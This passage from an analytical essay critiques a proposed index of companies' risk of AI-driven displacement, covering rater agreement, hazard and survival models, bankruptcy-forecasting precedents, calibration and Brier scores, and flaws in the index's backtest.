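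In the next table, the defensibility of each of five companies varies independently by 0.08 in either direction, with every other input fixed. The starting scores are the ones recalculated from the formula, not the published ones. Goldman's defensibility can't go above 1.

| Company | Defensibility | ADRI from the formula | Range of ADRI | Possible ranks (1 = most at risk) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
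| UPS | 0.45 | 5.2 | 4.4–5.9 | 1 |
| Salesforce | 0.80 | 1.5 | 0.9–2.1 | 2–4 |
| HCA Healthcare | 0.65 | 0.9 | 0.7–1.1 | 2–5 |
| JPMorgan | 0.88 | 0.5 | 0.2–0.8 | 3–5 |
| Goldman Sachs | 0.95 | 0.4 | 0–1.1 | 2–5 |

UPS ranks as the most at risk whatever the weights, but the order of the other four is mostly a matter of opinion about which weights to use. Goldman, for example, could be the safest of the five or the second most at risk. All four would stay in Barr's low-risk class, so the choice of weights matters less for sorting companies into broad classes than for ranking them.

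These are the extreme cases. A random test would produce narrower ranges, because errors in opposite directions for several companies at once are less likely than small errors. But the table varies only one of the inputs.

### When two raters score the same firm

How much a judged score might vary depends on how closely raters agree. Barr reports a small pilot in which two teams scored the same seven companies on their use of AI. He measures agreement with Kendall's tau, which is the share of company pairs that the two teams ranked in the same order minus the share they ranked in opposite orders. A tau of 1 means complete agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than expected by chance.

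Tau was 0.82 for data systems, process automation and AI leadership, so the teams agreed on the order of about 91% of pairs. It was 0.68, which is agreement on about 84% of pairs, for automated decisions and AI products, which depend more on interpreting what managers say on earnings calls. Barr gives no figure for the sixth score, employees' use of AI.

Those figures are respectable, but they cover only seven companies, some of which are easy to tell apart, since any two teams would rank Salesforce above a plumbing distributor. The main text calls the teams independent, while the supplement describes their scoring as two internal applications of the framework, so they may have agreed partly because they shared an understanding of how to score.

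Tau also doesn't measure differences in level. If one team gave every company a point more than the other did, tau would still be 1. But an extra point would shrink JPMorgan's gap from 1.16 to 0.16 and cut its ADRI by 86%.

The pilot didn't cover defensibility, although disagreement among raters about it would probably change a well-defended firm's ADRI more than disagreement about anything else. Barr proposes a proper study, in which three to five teams would score 12 to 15 companies from identical public data, and calls it the most important step before institutions rely on the framework. He hadn't carried it out when he published the paper.

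### What happened with ESG ratings

Investors have had a similar problem with ESG ratings, which score companies on their environmental, social and governance record. Agencies often rate the same company differently. *Aggregate Confusion* (Berg, Kölbel and Rigobon, 2022) compared six of the largest agencies, including MSCI, S&P Global and Sustainalytics. An earlier version of the study, with five agencies, found an average correlation of only 0.61 between their ratings, according to MIT Sloan.

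To find out why, Berg and colleagues sorted every agency's indicators into a common set of categories. They could then divide the disagreement into three parts:

| Source of disagreement | Meaning | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Measurement | Agencies measure the same thing in different ways | 56% |
| Scope | Agencies include different things | 38% |
| Weights | Agencies give the same things different importance | 6% |

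Weights had the smallest effect, probably because changing them only mixes the same scores in different proportions. If a company scores 6 on one category and 4 on another, moving from equal weights to 60% and 40% raises its total from 5.0 to 5.2. If a second agency measures the weaker category differently and gives it 7 instead of 4, the total under equal weights rises to 6.5. Weights matter even less when companies that score well in one category usually score well in the others. People still tend to argue about the weights, since anyone can see them and have an opinion on them.

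Berg and colleagues also found a rater effect, in which an agency's overall view of a company influenced how it scored particular categories. This could easily happen with AI, since an analyst who already thinks of JPMorgan as a leader in AI may score its defences generously too.

The 6% figure may not carry over to vulnerability scores. Each weight can matter more in an index with only three or four inputs, and a firm with very uneven scores, like X, can move a long way in the ranking. Weights still seem likely to matter less than scope and measurement. Analysts of AI risk already disagree about scope, since some score the tasks of a firm's workers and others score its products, share price or customers. Measurements also differ, as when eight language models gave the same tasks quite different exposure scores. An analyst with limited time should check how the inputs were measured before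 adjusting the weights.

AI vulnerability scores may eventually do better than ESG ratings because lost sales can be measured. Berg (2025) notes that disagreement among ESG ratings persists because, unlike credit ratings, they have no single measurable outcome. Vulnerability scores could in principle become more like credit ratings, although few people have yet collected data on lost sales.

Berg, Jay and colleagues (2023) found that ESG ratings are still informative despite their disagreement, especially in the relationship between ESG scores and share returns. They oppose standardising the ratings because that would entrench an imperfect measure and make it easier for firms to manipulate. If the same is true of AI exposure scores, an average of several independent scores would probably be more reliable than any one of them, provided they are meant to measure the same thing.

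### How far AI measures agree with one another

Existing measures of AI exposure often aren't closely related, and task scores and AI betas are almost unrelated. Averaging makes more sense for two task scores than for a task score and an AI beta, because averaging two task scores might cancel some of the errors in each.

Barr compares his scores for companies' use of AI with the share of each company's job advertisements that ask for AI skills. The rank correlation across his 14 companies is 0.88, which he takes as strong support for his scores. The scores also agree in direction with a Stanford ranking of companies' AI investment for 12 of the 14. The exceptions are HCA and Ford, which do a lot of AI research but score lower on deploying it.

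The 0.88 is less impressive than it looks, because the two measures aren't fully independent. Barr uses job advertisements as evidence, and he gives Zions a low score partly because it advertises few jobs requiring AI skills. Both measures also describe how much AI a company uses, which is only one part of the ADRI.

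## Turning a score into a probability

UPS ranks as the most at risk of the five companies recalculated from Barr's formula, but the ranking doesn't show whether its chance of displacement next year is 2% or 40%. A lender setting an interest rate needs that probability more than the rank. An analyst can estimate it from how often firms with similar traits lost business in the past, which is how researchers forecast bankruptcy. Barr skips this step and treats the score itself as a percentage.

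### Hazard and survival

Adding up a firm's yearly hazard rate, λ(t), over T years gives the cumulative hazard, Λ(T), and two probabilities follow from it:

probability of surviving T years without the event = e^(−Λ(T))

probability of the event within T years = 1 − e^(−Λ(T))

A firm with a constant hazard of 5% a year has a cumulative hazard of 0.05 × 2 = 0.10 over two years, so its probability of displacement is 1 − e^(−0.10) = 9.5%. This is slightly less than 10% because a firm that AI displaces in the first year is no longer at risk in the second. The difference grows with time, and after ten years the probability is 39% rather than 50%.

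A hazard rate can also be calculated from a survival rate. *The survival of start-ups in time of crisis* (2019) follows Italian start-ups from 2008 with the Kaplan–Meier method, which multiplies together the shares of remaining firms that survive each period. After ten years, 79.0% of the innovative start-ups had survived, against 68.7% of the others. The average hazards are therefore −ln(0.790)/10 = 2.4% a year and −ln(0.687)/10 = 3.8% a year. These averages are useful for comparing the two groups, but they assign the same risk to every firm in a group.

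### Estimating a hazard from past events

To estimate each firm's own hazard, the analyst builds a firm-year panel, a table with one row for each firm in each year. Each row contains the firm's traits at the start of the year and a 1 if the event happened during the year or a 0 if not. The invented panel below follows four companies for three years and leaves out the traits.

| Company | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | Years at risk |
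|---|---|---|---|---|
| Translation agency | 0 | 1 | no row | 2 |
| Picture library | 0 | 0 | no row (taken over) | 2 |
| Gym chain | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| Payroll software | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3 |

One event in ten firm-years gives a hazard of 10% a year. The gym chain and the payroll company are censored, meaning that the data end before anyone knows whether AI will displace them. The picture library is censored from the date of its takeover. Each still counts for the years the analyst could observe it. Dropping censored firms would leave only the translation agency, with one event in two firm-years, and raise the hazard to 50% a year.

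The estimate of 10% is also the one that makes the observed outcomes most likely. With a hazard of h in every row, the probability of one event and nine non-events in this order is h × (1 − h)^9, which is largest when h = 0.1. Statistical software uses the same principle, called maximum likelihood, when the hazard depends on traits. The usual choice for yearly data is a logit:

probability of the event this year = 1 / (1 + e^(−(α + βx)))

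Here x is a trait of the firm, α sets the general level of risk, and β sets how much the trait matters. Suppose x is a firm's overlap with a chatbot, scored from 0 to 10, and the estimates are α = −4 and β = 0.3. A firm with no overlap then has a 1.8% chance of displacement in a year, a firm scoring 5 has a 7.6% chance, and a firm scoring 10 has a 27% chance. With several traits, each gets its own β. These coefficients work like the weights in a composite index, except that the analyst estimates them from what happened to firms instead of choosing them.

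The main alternative is the Cox model:

hazard = h₀(t) × e^(βx)

The baseline hazard h₀(t) can take any shape over time. The hazard ratio is e^β, so if β is 0.3, each extra point of overlap multiplies the hazard by 1.35. *Determinants of Patent Survival in Emerging Economies* (2022) uses this model to study which Indian patents lapse because their owners stop paying renewal fees. The basic Cox model keeps the ratio between two firms' hazards constant while their traits stay the same, so it fits poorly if a trait protects firms only at first.

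Each trait score needs a date. An analyst who scores a firm's 2023 defences using a report written in 2025, or a language model trained on later data, lets information about the outcome leak into the forecast.

### Takeovers and changes of business

Censoring works well when a firm leaves the data for reasons unrelated to its risk, but takeovers are often related to risk. Owners may sell because they see customers leaving, as Chegg's board considered doing in 2025. In that case, a model that treats every takeover as uninformative will understate the hazard. If buyers prefer healthy firms, the model will overstate it.

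Takeovers also change the question that a probability answers. Suppose a firm has a displacement hazard of 5% a year and a takeover hazard of 4%. Ignoring takeovers, its chance of displacement within five years is 1 − e^(−0.25) = 22.1%. The chance that it suffers displacement while still independent is lower, because a buyer may get there first:

5/9 × (1 − e^(−0.45)) = 20.1%

The first figure suits a strategist who wants to know whether the business model will last, while the second suits a shareholder, who is paid out in a takeover.

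A change of business like Chegg's is harder to record. An analyst could end Chegg's record when the new strategy began, keep following the whole company, or follow only the homework segment. Following the segment seems best where the accounts allow it, because otherwise a firm that abandons a failing product could look like a survivor.

### The example of bankruptcy

Bankruptcy is the best-developed case of this kind of forecasting. It has a clear date and decades of records. Shumway (1999), in *Forecasting Bankruptcy More Accurately*, argued that earlier researchers had used the wrong type of model. They had typically taken one observation per firm, from the year before bankruptcy if the firm had failed, and sorted the firms into two groups. That method ignores the earlier years in which a failing firm looked just as weak but survived, so it exaggerates how much the warning signs matter.

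Shumway used every year of every firm's history and found that half of the accounting variables in two well-known earlier models had no statistical relation to bankruptcy. A firm's market size, its past share returns and the volatility specific to its shares were strongly related to bankruptcy. A model combining accounting and market data forecast bankruptcies more accurately than the alternatives in data not used to estimate the models.

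The same mistake would be easy to make with AI. A study comparing Chegg in 2022 with a random healthy company would find that Chegg had high customer turnover, but it would miss the firms with equally high turnover, such as gym chains, that lost nothing to AI.

*In Search of Distress Risk* (Campbell, Hilscher and Szilagyi, 2008) estimates a monthly logit on 1.7 million firm-months of US listed companies, using two definitions of the event. The first, bankruptcy, gave 797 events between 1963 and 1998. The second, failure, added firms that an exchange delisted for financial reasons or that received a D (default) rating, and gave 1,614 events by 2003. The choice of definition hardly mattered until the 1990s. In 1998, 49 firms went bankrupt and 150 failed, so the yearly rate was 0.5% for bankruptcy and 1.5% for failure.

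The next table gives their estimates of how an average firm's probability of failing in the coming month changes when one trait rises by a standard deviation.

| Trait | Change in probability of failure |
|---|---|
| Liabilities relative to assets | +156% |
| Share-price volatility | +64% |
| Market size | +17% |
| Market value relative to book value | +9% |
| Cash holdings | −21% |
| Past share returns relative to the market | −28% |
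| Profitability | −44% |
| Price per share | −56% |

The sign on market size is surprising, but size and price per share are strongly correlated, and Campbell and colleagues think the size term mostly corrects for that. In forecasts a year or more ahead, larger firms were less likely to fail.

"In Search of Distress Risk" averages profitability and share returns over the past year, halving the weight for each quarter further back, because a long run of losses is a better warning of bankruptcy than one bad quarter. The same is probably true of displacement, so three years of falling sign-ups would be a better warning than a single weak term.

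The forecasts get much worse at longer horizons. Campbell and colleagues report a pseudo-R², which measures improvement over a model that gives every firm the same probability, of 0.31 for failure in the next month, 0.11 a year ahead and 0.04 three years ahead. They compare very short forecasts to predicting a heart attack from a person falling to the floor clutching their chest. Debt and recent share returns lost most of their predictive power at longer horizons, while volatility kept nearly all of it. A displacement model would presumably behave the same way. Falling sales would predict next year's falling sales very well, but a board needs a warning from traits that are visible before sales fall.

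Even the riskiest firms usually survive a year. When Campbell and colleagues sorted firms by their estimated risk a year ahead, the riskiest 1% had an average failure probability of 0.8% a month, or about 9% a year, compared with 0.011% a month for the safest 5%. That 70-fold difference is very useful to someone who holds shares in hundreds of firms.

None of these coefficients can be applied to displacement, because debt is the strongest predictor of failure and has little to do with whether customers leave. The method can still be used if the relationship between the predictors and the outcome is stable over time, as it seems to be for bankruptcy. *Have Financial Statements Become Less Informative?* found that a hazard model with only three variables predicted bankruptcy well from 1962 to 2002, with a slight loss of predictive power in the later years. Generative AI is too new for a similar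 forty-year test of displacement.

Judged scores, such as defensibility, would also add a lot of noise to the inputs. *Forecasting Bankruptcy with Incomplete Information* (Xu, 2014) builds hazard models that allow for noisy data and tests them on more than two million firm-months from 1979 to 2012. The models forecast bankruptcy better than standard ones throughout a ten-year test period, and the improvement was larger where the information about firms was poorer. An analyst estimating a displacement hazard from two raters' scores would be wise to allow for noise in a similar way.

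### When technology drives firms out

Some researchers have estimated survival models for industries undergoing technological upheaval, which is closer to the case of AI. The event they model is usually exit from the industry, which is more drastic than losing market share.

Christensen, Suarez and Utterback (1996), in *Strategies for Survival in Fast-Changing Industries*, studied makers of hard disk drives from 1975 to 1990. All 17 firms in the industry in 1976 had failed or been bought by 1990. Another 124 firms entered, and 100 of those failed. Christensen and colleagues chose a discrete-time model over the Cox model because it needs weaker assumptions and can include more traits that change over time. Each firm's record included the technologies its products used each year.

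Between 1973 and 1986 the disk drive industry settled on a standard design that included disks sealed inside a dust-free case and control electronics built into the drive. Firms that adopted its key elements were more than twice as likely to survive as firms that ignored them. Using the newest components made no significant difference. Firms also did better if they entered new markets with proven components than if they entered established markets with better ones. Christensen and colleagues conclude that managers' choices mattered more than outside forces. That is encouraging for boards, although managers at strong firms may have found it easier to choose well.

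The effect of a firm's trait on its survival can reverse as a technology matures. *The Role of Pre-Entry Experience, Entry Timing, and Product Technology Strategies* (Bayus and Agarwal, 2007) studied US personal-computer makers from 1974 to 1994. Among early entrants, companies from other industries survived longer than start-ups, but among later entrants the start-ups survived longer. Only about a third of the firms that entered before 1985 had started with the Intel processors that became the standard, and the companies from other industries were better at switching. Once the standard was settled, survival depended on selling the latest technology, and start-ups worried less about undercutting their own older products.

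A hazard model estimated on the first ten years of that industry would have treated being a start-up as a risk factor, just before it became an advantage. Estimates from the first four years of generative AI could go wrong in the same way. For example, deep integration with customers' software may protect a company today but matter much less once AI agents can move a customer's data to a rival.

Exit can also come long after the invention that causes it. *The Life-Cycle of a Competitive Industry* traces a wave of exits among US tyre makers in the 1920s to a mixing machine invented in 1916. In its model, firms leave when they fail to implement a new technology. Panel data on tyre makers ending in 1919 might have shown hardly any effect on exits.

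### Reading the ADRI as a percentage

Barr divides a firm's ADRI by 100 and uses the result as its hazard, without estimating anything from past displacement. A score of 5 therefore means a 5% chance of displacement per year. Over two years, this gives the 9.5% calculated above, which he rounds to 10%, and a score of 7 gives 1 − e^(−0.14) = 13%.

Barr defines a displacement event as a loss of at least one percentage point of market share, or a fall of at least 1.5 percentage points in EBITDA margin (earnings before interest, tax, depreciation and amortisation, as a share of revenue), within 12 months. He took the thresholds from the low end of the losses that companies usually blame on price competition. Such low thresholds make false alarms more likely, because more firms cross them, although Barr describes them as conservative and intended to avoid false alarms.

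The definition causes several other problems:

- It doesn't mention AI. UPS's EBITDA margin fell from 19% in 2021 to 16% in 2023, so it must have dropped by at least 1.5 points in one of the two years. Barr himself attributes the fall to lower volumes after the pandemic and a new labour contract.
- A point of market share means different things to different firms. A company with 40% of its market crosses the threshold by losing a fortieth of its sales, but one with 0.8% couldn't cross it even by closing.
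- Banks don't report EBITDA margins, and Barr leaves them out of his own test of margins for that reason. For JPMorgan and Zions, his two main examples, only the market-share half of the definition can apply.
- A firm can lose a point of share, win it back and lose it again. Barr's hazard applies to a firm in the "nondisplaced state", but he does not explain when a firm returns to it.

Barr also defines the constant that turns scores into hazards in two ways. Next to the equation and in his table of notation, it is 100, with no units. A paragraph after the equation, it is 12 months. His two-year figures only fit 100. Dividing a score of 5 by 12 would give a hazard of 42% a year, or a 57% chance of displacement within two years. The 12 months may be the length of the window in which he measures the event, given here by mistake.

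The choice of 100 has no evidence behind it either. If Barr had set the constant that scales the ADRI at 1.7 instead of about 3.4, every firm's score and hazard would double while the ranking stayed the same. Because scores are meant to stop at 10, no firm can have a hazard above 10% a year or a two-year probability above 18%. That limit comes from the scale, not from any record of displaced firms. An estimated logit avoids this arbitrary level because maximum likelihood sets α so that the average predicted probability equals the share of rows in which the event happened.

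Barr's formula is close to a hazard model in its form. After taking logarithms, it becomes

ln(hazard) = ln(gap) + ln(speed) + ln(1 − defensibility) + constant

This is a Cox-style model in which Barr has fixed every coefficient at one. Raising a firm's defensibility from 0.80 to 0.92 therefore cuts its hazard by 60%. If a panel of real firms gave a defensibility coefficient of 0.3, the same improvement would cut the hazard by only 24%. Estimating the three coefficients would be a much better use of data than refining individual scores, such as JPMorgan's 0.88.

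Barr's published score for HCA Healthcare implies a 7.3% chance of displacement within two years, while the score recalculated from his formula implies 1.8%. A hospital lender would price those risks quite differently.

Barr writes that linking ADRI scores to firms' later market shares and margins is still to be done, and he lists it among nine research priorities. Until someone does it, a score of 5 is better read as "higher than 4" than as 5% a year. Checking whether the percentages are accurate would require a separate test.

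### If the hazard rises as AI improves

Barr's two-year figures use a constant hazard, though he expects competitive pressure to accelerate as AI improves. He says validation may show that a Weibull or Gompertz hazard fits better. Both are standard shapes that can rise over time. A Weibull hazard changes as a power of time, while a Gompertz hazard grows by a fixed percentage each year.

The table compares three invented hazards. The Gompertz hazard, λ(t) = 0.045 × e^(0.2t), starts at 4.5% and grows about 22% a year. The Weibull hazard, λ(t) = 0.075 × √t, starts at zero and reaches 7.5% after a year.

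| Probability of displacement within | Constant hazard, 5% a year | Gompertz | Weibull |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 4.9% | 4.9% | 4.9% |
| 2 years | 9.5% | 10.5% | 13.2% |
| 5 years | 22.1% | 32.1% | 42.8% |
| 10 years | 39.3% | 76.2% | 79.4% |

All three hazard shapes give the same probability for the first year, so one year of results could not show which is correct. By year ten, the constant hazard gives half the probability of the others. The choice of shape hardly matters to a lender with a two-year loan, but a private equity firm planning to sell a company in five years could have an estimate that is off by a factor of two.

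The ADRI lets hazards rise as AI improves, but not by much more. The urgency multiplier is already close to its maximum and can raise hazards by only another 3%. Better AI also widens the gap for a firm that doesn't change, but Barr caps the rise in an industry's ceiling at 35%. If neither bank changed anything and AI kept improving indefinitely, JPMorgan's hazard would rise from about 0.5% to 1% a year and Zions's from 2.6% to 3.3%. These increases are very modest for an index meant to capture a technology that improves this fast.

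A rising hazard isn't certain, however. *The risk of death in newborn businesses during the first years* (2020) fitted nine kinds of hazard curve, including some that rise to a peak and then fall, to firms started in each year from 1977 to 2011. The hazard of displacement by AI could also peak and then fall if the most exposed firms are displaced first.

The average hazard can fall even when no firm is getting safer. Suppose half of all firms face a constant hazard of 10% a year and the other half 1%, so the average starts at 5.5%. After ten years, AI has displaced nearly two-thirds of the first group but only a tenth of the second, and the average hazard among the remaining firms is 3.6%. An analyst who looked only at the average might wrongly conclude that individual firms were becoming safer.

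To separate these effects, the panel needs to include AI's ability at each firm's kind of work as a trait, alongside the firm's own defences. A single index of AI progress would not be enough, because it has one value a year for all firms and only about four years of data since ChatGPT's release. But AI became good at different kinds of work at different times. If the hazard for homework services jumped in late 2022, while the hazard for picture libraries rose only after image models improved, that would be much better evidence of a link to AI than a rise across all firms in the same year.

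## Do the probabilities match what happens?

On Barr's scale, a company with a score of 5 has a 5% chance of displacement in a year. The outcome for one company can't confirm or refute that figure, because an event with a 5% chance usually doesn't happen, but the outcomes for a hundred such companies can. If about five of them cross the threshold within the year, the probability is right on average, and if twenty do, it is far too low.

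Calibration is how closely stated probabilities match observed frequencies. Discrimination is a score's ability to rank firms that are later displaced above those that aren't. A score can have either without the other. For example, an index that gave every firm the average risk would be well calibrated but useless for choosing between firms.

### A good ranking with the wrong probabilities

A reliability table groups firms by their stated probability and compares it with what happened to them. This one uses 1,000 invented firms.

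| Stated probability | Firms | Displacements expected | Displacements observed | Observed frequency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 500 | 10 | 50 | 10% |
| 5% | 300 | 15 | 75 | 25% |
| 10% | 200 | 20 | 100 | 50% |
| All firms | 1,000 | 45 | 225 | 22.5% |

The index ranks these firms well. For a randomly chosen pair of one displaced firm and one other firm, the displaced firm has the higher stated probability 72% of the time, counting ties as half, compared with 50% for guessing. But the stated probabilities are too low by a factor of five in every row, so a lender who used them to set interest rates would lose a lot of money.

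The Brier score measures both qualities at once. It is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which is 1 for a displacement and 0 otherwise:

Brier score = average of (stated probability − outcome)²

The score is the average squared difference between each firm's stated probability and its outcome (1 if displaced, 0 if not), so lower is better. In the 10% row, each displaced firm adds (0.10 − 1)² = 0.81 and each of the others adds (0.10 − 0)² = 0.01. The average over all 1,000 firms is 0.198. Giving every firm the same 22.5% probability would score 0.174, so the index does worse than a forecast that doesn't rank firms. Multiplying every stated probability by five doesn't change the ranking and lowers the score to 0.151.

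A Brier score means little without a baseline for comparison. If only 2% of firms suffer displacement, an analyst who gives every firm a 0% probability scores 0.02, which looks excellent.

### How often ordinary firms lose margin

Barr counts any fall of at least 1.5 percentage points in EBITDA margin within 12 months as a displacement event, whatever the cause. The stated probabilities should therefore be at least as high as the base rate, which is how often ordinary firms lose that much margin.

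There seems to be no published count, but a rough estimate can be made from *The Base Rate Book*, a Credit Suisse report by Mauboussin, Callahan and Majd (2016). They followed the operating margins of the world's thousand largest listed companies from 1950 to 2015, excluding financial companies and utilities but including companies that later disappeared. When they sorted the companies into five groups by margin, the top and bottom groups were 21 percentage points apart. If margins followed a bell curve, the middles of those two groups would be 2.56 standard deviations apart, so one standard deviation would be about 21 / 2.56 = 8.2 points.

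Margins in one year had a correlation of 0.91 with margins in the next. The standard deviation of the yearly change is therefore about

8.2 × √(2 × (1 − 0.91)) = 3.5 points

A fall of 1.5 points is less than half of that, so it must be common, but how common depends on the shape of the distribution. Company results usually have many small changes and a few enormous ones, so the last column uses the Laplace distribution, which has a sharper peak and fatter tails than a normal distribution.

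| Fall in margin within a year | Share of firms, bell curve | Share of firms, fatter tails |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 points or more | 33% | 27% |
| 3 points or more | 19% | 15% |
| 5 points or more | 8% | 7% |

Between a quarter and a third of large companies probably lose 1.5 points of operating margin in an ordinary year. Unlike EBITDA, operating margin counts depreciation as a cost, but that difference can't plausibly explain the gap between 27% and 5%. Smaller companies' margins are probably even more volatile.

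Data from recent years fit the estimate. S&P Global (2025) found that margins shrank at 57% of companies whose supply-chain partners were doing well and at 67% of those whose partners were doing badly, though it counted falls of any size. Bloomberg Government's *US Firms’ Gross Margins Decline Amid Tariff Costs, Survey Says* (2025) describes a 2025 KPMG survey in which more than half of US businesses said that tariffs had directly lowered their gross margins.

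The ADRI's probabilities are too low to match this rate. Barr's 14 published scores average 2.7, which implies a 2.7% chance of an event in a year, about a tenth of the base rate. Even the maximum score of 10 implies a risk well below that of an ordinary company. Counting events under the other half of the definition, a lost point of market share, would widen the gap.

Raising the threshold would help, though the measure would still count falls from any cause. With either distribution, about 5% of firms lose 5.7 points or more in a year, so a typical risk of 5% would match a threshold nearly four times as high as Barr's.

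### Isolating AI's share

Barr could argue that the ADRI covers only losses caused by AI. With a base rate of 27%, a score of 5 would then mean that AI causes roughly one in five of such a company's margin falls. That isn't absurd, but testing it requires separating the falls caused by AI from the rest.

One way to check is to compare firms whose products overlap heavily with what AI models do with similar firms whose products don't, before and after ChatGPT's release. The figures below are invented.

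| Share of firms losing 1.5 points in a year | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| High overlap with AI | 27% | 34% | +7 |
| Low overlap with AI | 27% | 30% | +3 |

Three points of the change reflect an economy that worsened for everyone, and the remaining four are the estimate of AI's effect. This estimate doesn't require deciding why any particular company lost margin. An index is well calibrated if its average stated probability for the first group is about 4%.

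An 80% chance of detecting a difference that small at the usual 5% significance level requires about 4,000 firm-years in each of the four cells. The largest one-year sample in the IDE study by Kakhbod and colleagues has 50,028 firm-years over 23 years, or about 2,200 a year. At that rate, the 8,000 firm-years needed after ChatGPT would take almost four years of accounts, so the 2023–2026 filings might just be enough.

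The comparison also assumes that nothing else affected the two groups differently, but tariffs did. They hurt companies that import goods much more than companies that sell software, so they would raise losses in the low-overlap group and make AI's damage look smaller. Comparing firms only within the same sector and year, as Kakhbod and colleagues do, removes much of that problem, but it also misses any harm that AI does to a whole sector at once, which is what investors feared for software. An analyst should probably report both versions. It would also help to repeat the comparison at dates when AI could have had no effect, as Ibrahim and Zaki did with Reddit.

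Analysts could also choose an event that has fewer other causes. For example, they could count only product lines whose sales fall 20% behind those of similar products, then have two people who haven't seen the scores judge from company filings whether AI was the main reason. Chegg's homework business would easily qualify. This method ties events more closely to AI but leaves far fewer of them, and managers' explanations in the filings aren't always reliable.

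### Barr's backtest

Barr reports one test against outcomes. He reconstructed scores for ten non-financial companies as of the end of 2021, using only documents available by then, and compared them with the change in each company's EBITDA margin from 2021 to 2023. The table adds the ADRI he published for each company in 2026.

| Company | AI score, 2021 | Change in EBITDA margin, 2021–2023 | Published ADRI, 2026 |
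|---|---|---|---|
| Palo Alto Networks | 7.0 | +13.0 points | 1.2 |
| Salesforce | 6.2 | +8.0 | 2.1 |
| ServiceNow | 5.8 | +6.0 | 1.8 |
| Rockwell Automation | 4.3 | +4.0 | 3.5 |
| Target | 4.0 | −2.0 | 3.2 |
| HCA Healthcare | 3.3 | +1.0 | 3.8 |
| UPS | 3.0 | −3.0 | 4.2 |
| CVS Health | 2.6 | −0.3 | 3.1 |
| Ferguson | 2.3 | +1.0 | 4.2 |
| Ford | 2.2 | −2.0 | 4.8 |

The backtest checks whether companies that used more AI went on to widen their margins. It does not directly test the ADRI, because the 2021 score measures only how much AI a company uses, not defensibility or the industry's speed of adoption.

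Barr reports a rank correlation of 0.818 with a p-value below 0.001. Recalculating the correlation from his table gives 0.77. The table contains two ties, between Target and Ford and between HCA and Ferguson, and breaking both in the order that best fits the score gives 0.818. Unrounded margins may have broken them that way. Breaking them the other way gives 0.72. Even if the correlation is 0.818, the reported p-value is too small, because with ten companies it should be about 0.005.

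A bigger problem is that the correlation depends entirely on the top four companies. They rank in the same order on both measures, and without them the correlation is −0.09. Three of the four sell software or cybersecurity. Barr says the correlation is meaningfully stronger than a baseline using company size or industry would predict, but a simpler rule does as well. Scoring a company 1 if it sells software or cybersecurity and 0 if it doesn't gives a rank correlation of 0.80 with the margin changes. Data on ten companies isn't enough to separate the benefits of using AI from whatever else raised software margins in those two years.

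Revenue would be a more natural sign of displacement. Barr finds a correlation of only 0.47 between the scores and revenue growth, which isn't significant, and explains that he designed the score to predict margins, not sales. Among the six lowest-scoring companies, the correlation is −0.83. Six companies are too few to prove much, but Ford and Ferguson, which had the lowest AI scores, grew faster than the other four.

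Barr acknowledges several weaknesses. He attributes the falls in margin at Target, UPS and Ford to an inventory write-down, a labour contract with lower volumes, and losses on electric vehicles and a closed self-driving unit, respectively, and doesn't count them against his framework. These explanations are plausible, but he looked for special circumstances mainly where margins disappointed, and a software company can also have two lucky years. The exclusions also affect his claim that the score correctly ranked every unconfounded pair of companies in the same sector. UPS scored higher than Ferguson, which Barr puts in the same group, but its margin fell while Ferguson's rose. He leaves out that pair because he treats UPS as confounded. Among the banks, he likewise explains away Goldman Sachs, which scored highly but became less efficient.

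The ten companies allow a crude check of the ADRI's probabilities. The published scores imply about 0.6 displacement events among them over two years. Three companies lost 2 points of margin or more. If the scores were right, three or more events would happen only about 2% of the time. The check is crude because Barr's event covers 12 months instead of two years, and the scores date from 2026.

The same scores seem to rank companies well. In 83% of pairs where one company lost 2 points and the other didn't, the one that did had the higher ADRI. But Barr published the scores in 2026, when he already knew which companies had struggled, so the result is less impressive than if he had published them in 2021.

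### Scores that already know the outcome

Barr's backtest is in-sample, as he concedes, although he calls it a "holdout prediction exercise". The data that informed his parameters come from the same period as the outcomes. He developed part of the framework with AI capability data from 2025 and 2026, and the team that scored the companies for 2021 knew what had happened to them since. Even with the evidence restricted to old documents, a scorer who remembers Target's bad 2022 may read its 2021 annual report a little more harshly.

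Language models have the same problem on a larger scale. A model trained in 2025 has thousands of articles about Chegg's collapse in its training data, so its rating of Chegg's defences "as of 2021" partly reflects that collapse. The risk is smaller when the model only summarises a document, as in the IDE study, whose filings date from 1993 to 2019. Kakhbod and colleagues told the model not to speculate beyond the patent abstracts, and they found that differently worded prompts gave very similar summaries. This shows that the wording mattered little, but the model could have used hindsight under every prompt.

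Removing company names and dates from the text makes it harder for a model to recall what happened to a company, although the model can often still identify the company from its products. A stronger check is to compare the score's accuracy before and after the end of the model's training data. If the model predicts displacement well up to that date and poorly afterwards, it was probably recalling outcomes from its training data.

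Survivorship causes a less obvious form of hindsight. Barr chose his companies in 2026, so all ten had survived as large listed businesses. Suppose an index had marked 100 companies as high-risk in 2021. Ten have since closed or been sold, some of which may have been the clearest cases of displacement, and nine of the remaining 90 have lost customers to AI. An analyst who counts only the remaining companies finds a displacement rate of 10%, but the rate for the original 100 could be anywhere from 9% to 19%, depending on how many of the other ten were displaced by AI.

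### AI changes faster than the results arrive

A two-year probability issued in early 2026 can't be checked until companies publish their accounts in 2028. Barr argues that an assessment with a fixed view of AI's abilities goes badly out of date within 18 to 24 months, so by his own standard, the view of AI behind his probabilities will be out of date by the time anyone can check them.

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, estimates that the length of tasks AI agents can complete with a 50% success rate doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025. At that rate, it would grow roughly elevenfold during a two-year test. A hazard rate estimated from companies that lost customers to chatbots in 2023 may be a poor guide to the risk for companies whose customers now use agents.

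The ADRI's urgency factor is supposed to adjust for this, but it is capped at 1.5 and was already 1.45 in early 2026. It reaches the cap when Barr's index of AI capability reaches 2.0. That index rose from 1.74 in August 2025 to 1.90 in December. At the same pace it would have reached 2.0 by about March 2026, and improvements in AI since then would not have raised the urgency factor.

One benchmark in Barr's capability index, a mathematics competition, was already at 100% in December 2025, so it can't measure further progress. He plans to replace a benchmark once the five best models average more than 90% on it, and to link the old and new series as statisticians do with consumer prices. That would let the index keep registering progress, but it wouldn't establish that a rise of 0.1 means the same increase in danger for a bank in 2028 as in 2024.

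New customer numbers, visits from search engines and renewal rates change before annual margins do. Chegg's difficulty in attracting new students, for example, was visible in such figures. An analyst could test a score against them every quarter instead of waiting for annual margins, then check later whether changes in them led to lost revenue.

### What a fair test would need

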